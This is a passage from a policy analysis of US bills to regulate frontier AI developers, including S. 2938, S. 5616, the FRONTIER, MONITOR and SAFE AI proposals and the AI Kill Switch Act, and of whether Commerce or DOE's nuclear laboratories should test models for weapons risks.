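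Jacobs also argues that the country must prevent "another Three-Mile Island", the 1979 accident in which a Pennsylvania reactor partly melted down. The comparison supports testing AI that might operate nuclear facilities. It is less relevant to a chatbot that reveals a weapon design, which is the risk NNSA's testers know best.

Opponents of regulation have reason to see S. 2938 as a step toward licensing. The bill calls for licensing recommendations from the Secretary, and it would itself bar developers from deploying their systems unless they participate in its program. The Cato Institute's complaint about disguised licensing fits this mandatory program, with its daily fines, much better than the White House's voluntary process.

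People who want stricter rules could object that a developer can fail every test and still release its model, and that the ATOMIC Act does not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks. The bill's sponsors might answer that NNSA can start the nuclear tests quickly because it has already done similar work by agreement.

Both bills would also give the national laboratories copies of competing companies' models, or at least access to them, adding to the espionage risk that CSIS has warned about. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring DOE to test models at the developer's site whenever possible, although the most secret nuclear tests would still need a classified facility.

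### Where the bills stand

S. 2938 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The ATOMIC Act is still a House bill. These bills and the GENESIS Act will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the House and Senate pass them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the bills would compete with the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, which would give the Commerce Department the main powers over frontier developers.

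## Bills that give the power to other departments

The three main proposals for regulating frontier AI developers in December 2026 would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have done the same, using DOE's expertise without giving the Secretary of Energy any power over a company.

### The 2024 proposal for a review office

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. The bill cites testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from general-purpose models.

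S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The office could have required developers to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but no others. These requirements are much narrower than those in S. 2938, which also covers effects on jobs and civil liberties. S. 5616 covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would have applied to the example company.

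The office would design an evaluation, which the developer would run on its own model. Before deploying the model, the developer would have to notify the office in writing and send it the results. The office would compare the results with a "baseline risk", which is how easily someone could create the same threat without a frontier model. A model that only repeated a chemistry textbook would therefore be unlikely to fail.

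The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days, demand more material and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit.

Developers would also have had to follow CISA's security standards for model weights. CISA is the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. The Under Secretary could have fined violators up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the law. S. 2938 does not expressly provide for court enforcement by the Attorney General.

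The bill banned the deployment of models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, but it did not expressly require developers to wait for the review. A company could have submitted its results, published the weights the same day and argued that it had complied. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this serious gap by regulation, because the bill let him set timelines.

DOE and NNSA were two of the eight agencies the office would have had to coordinate with. Each would have lent it at least one employee for a year or more, and the Secretary of Energy would have helped write the standards for adversarial testing. But neither agency could have demanded anything from a developer, and the Under Secretary could have cleared or prohibited a model without their agreement. The bill expired when that Congress ended, 15 days after Romney introduced it.

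### The proposals before Congress in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill took its central provisions from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published seven weeks earlier.

In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

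- Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations must publish a safety report when it releases the model. It must also tell Commerce about a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of learning of it.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must register with Commerce. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an outside auditor.
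- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must give a private verifier, licensed by Commerce, access to its records, staff and systems.

If the example company had spent little beyond the $140 million for its training run, it would have to publish the report but not register. Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if more efficient training produced dangerous abilities below that level.

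Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the administration's arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That arrangement is unpublished, whereas companies could read MONITOR's requirements in the law. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress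 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that only legislation could make every company accept them.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before developers use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This goes beyond the four demands because it would restrict a company's research as well as its products. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

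None of the three would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have, and for that reason Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it harmful on balance as written, despite calling it the best federal framework yet proposed.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, and it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order could stop a model running on the developer's own computers but would do little about weights already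 downloaded.

The table's entries for MONITOR, SAFE AI and the Kill Switch Act are based on these summaries. The FRONTIER entries combine the July text with the revised bill's power to block models.

| Bill | Demands it would make binding | How the government would enforce them | Part for DOE or the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, expired) | All four, though the developer runs the tests | Fines up to $1 million a day, court orders, prison | Helps design tests and standards, lends staff |
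| FRONTIER Act | Notification; access for private verifiers at the largest developers; security under the developer's own plan; delay if the government blocks a model | Fines up to $1 million a day for most violations, court orders | None in the rules on registration, reporting and audits |
| MONITOR Act | Testing by private verifiers; no release without approval, so the developer must also notify the government | Refusal of approval | None named |
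| SAFE AI draft | Notification of incidents; access for government testers; safety standards; delay if Commerce blocks a model | Civil penalties, emergency orders, liability for harm | None named |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Withdrawal in an emergency | Shutdown order | Homeland Security holds the power |

Jacobs and Representative Celeste Maloy also sponsored the ATOMIC Act, so they evidently support having both a general regulator in Commerce and nuclear testers in DOE. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, two groups of government testers could ask a large developer for the same model.

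Like S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act, the introduced bills will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes them first, which looks unlikely. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 votes in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

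Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write safety standards with other agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). NIST is part of Commerce and houses CAISI. Developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met the standards.

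### Commerce or DOE?

Poneman and others favor DOE because of its classified facilities, cleared staff and knowledge of nuclear weapons. Their argument is very strong for testing AI models for nuclear risks, which Commerce's own staff could not do without the same clearances and training. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where the NSA and CISA have their own expertise. DOE's laboratories also study biological threats, but so do the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon. A regulator also has to write rules, hear objections and penalize companies that never agreed to work for it. Parts of DOE regulate appliance makers and gas exporters this way, but NNSA, which has the weapons expertise, mainly supervises its own contractors.

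Commerce already works with developers through CAISI's testing agreements, and a law could make those terms mandatory without moving the work to another department. The Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law, with a director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

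The Commerce Department also controls exports of chips and software, and it used that power against Anthropic in June. S. 5616 would have added to the department's existing contact with industry by requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. DOE does not regulate those companies in a comparable way.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), however, Cantwell complains that the Commerce Department "fails to enforce its own controls" on technology exports. She still wants NIST to write the safety standards, so she seems to object to how Secretary Howard Lutnick runs export enforcement rather than to putting AI oversight in Commerce. But the same Secretary would oversee both. Under S. 5616, the Secretary would also have decided developers' appeals, so a Secretary eager to promote American technology could have overturned his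 own safety office's decisions.

DOE has a similar conflict of interest because it wants data centers on its land and relies on AI companies for the Genesis Mission. Either department could end up promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department responsible only for AI would have no data centers to promote, but it would need time to hire staff, obtain clearances and build secure facilities.

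A department's capacity to assess models may matter as much as which department is chosen. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a plan to make a model's release depend on an assessment, warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues instead that competing private verifiers could keep up with AI and that fixed rules cannot.

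Freedman's approach is poorly suited to testing AI models for nuclear risks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a nuclear weapon when that help is not publicly available, and a private verifier would normally lack the classified information and security clearances needed to recognize it.

### DOE testing for another regulator

Congress could let Commerce make demands of developers and have DOE run the tests that need its expertise. The simplest way to start would be for DOE to lend staff. An NNSA scientist assigned to Commerce, as S. 5616 proposed, would work under Commerce's powers, so DOE would need no powers of its own. But the most sensitive nuclear tests would still have to take place in a classified facility, and Commerce would have to send the model to DOE for those tests.

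The law should expressly allow contractors' employees at DOE laboratories to receive model weights. S. 5616 required developers to give material to the Under Secretary and required the office to coordinate with DOE, but it did not specify whether a contractor's employees at Los Alamos could receive the weights. As with S. 2938, developers would want limits on how the laboratories could use and keep the weights, and penalties that clearly covered contractors.

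Paying for the tests would be easier. The Economy Act of 1932 generally lets one agency buy services from another if a private company could not provide them as cheaply or conveniently. No private company can offer official nuclear weapons testing, so Commerce could easily justify the purchase. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its Commerce office and nothing specifically for DOE. If the office spent most of that money on its own staff, it might have little left to buy tests.

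The FRONTIER Act could also involve DOE through its private verifiers. The July text lets a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to an organization with special expertise, which might include a national laboratory. But subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier, and a laboratory that uses free AI tools from the developer might not qualify. Congress could exempt the laboratories from those rules. A safer option would be to have NNSA do the nuclear part of the assessment for Commerce, without the laboratory staff who work with the developer.

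Congress would also have to decide how much weight DOE's findings carry. S. 5616 used the term "coordination", which would have let the Under Secretary clear a model over NNSA's objection. Under Part 810, by contrast, the Secretary of Energy cannot authorize a nuclear technology transfer unless the State Department agrees. A similar rule for AI would make sense if it covered only nuclear risks, because a rule covering every risk would let DOE hold up a model over a cyber problem that another agency understood better. The law would also need a deadline for the tests, which S. 2938 lacks, and a rule for what happens if NNSA misses it.

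The hardest provisions would concern evidence. If Commerce prohibited a model because its output revealed a weapons secret, the company would want to see that output, and its lawyers might not have security clearances. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. A developer would probably have similar rights if the government barred it from selling a finished model. Congress could require NNSA to prepare an unclassified summary for the company. It could also let judges examine the full test results in private, as it already does when groups challenge their designation as foreign terrorist organizations.
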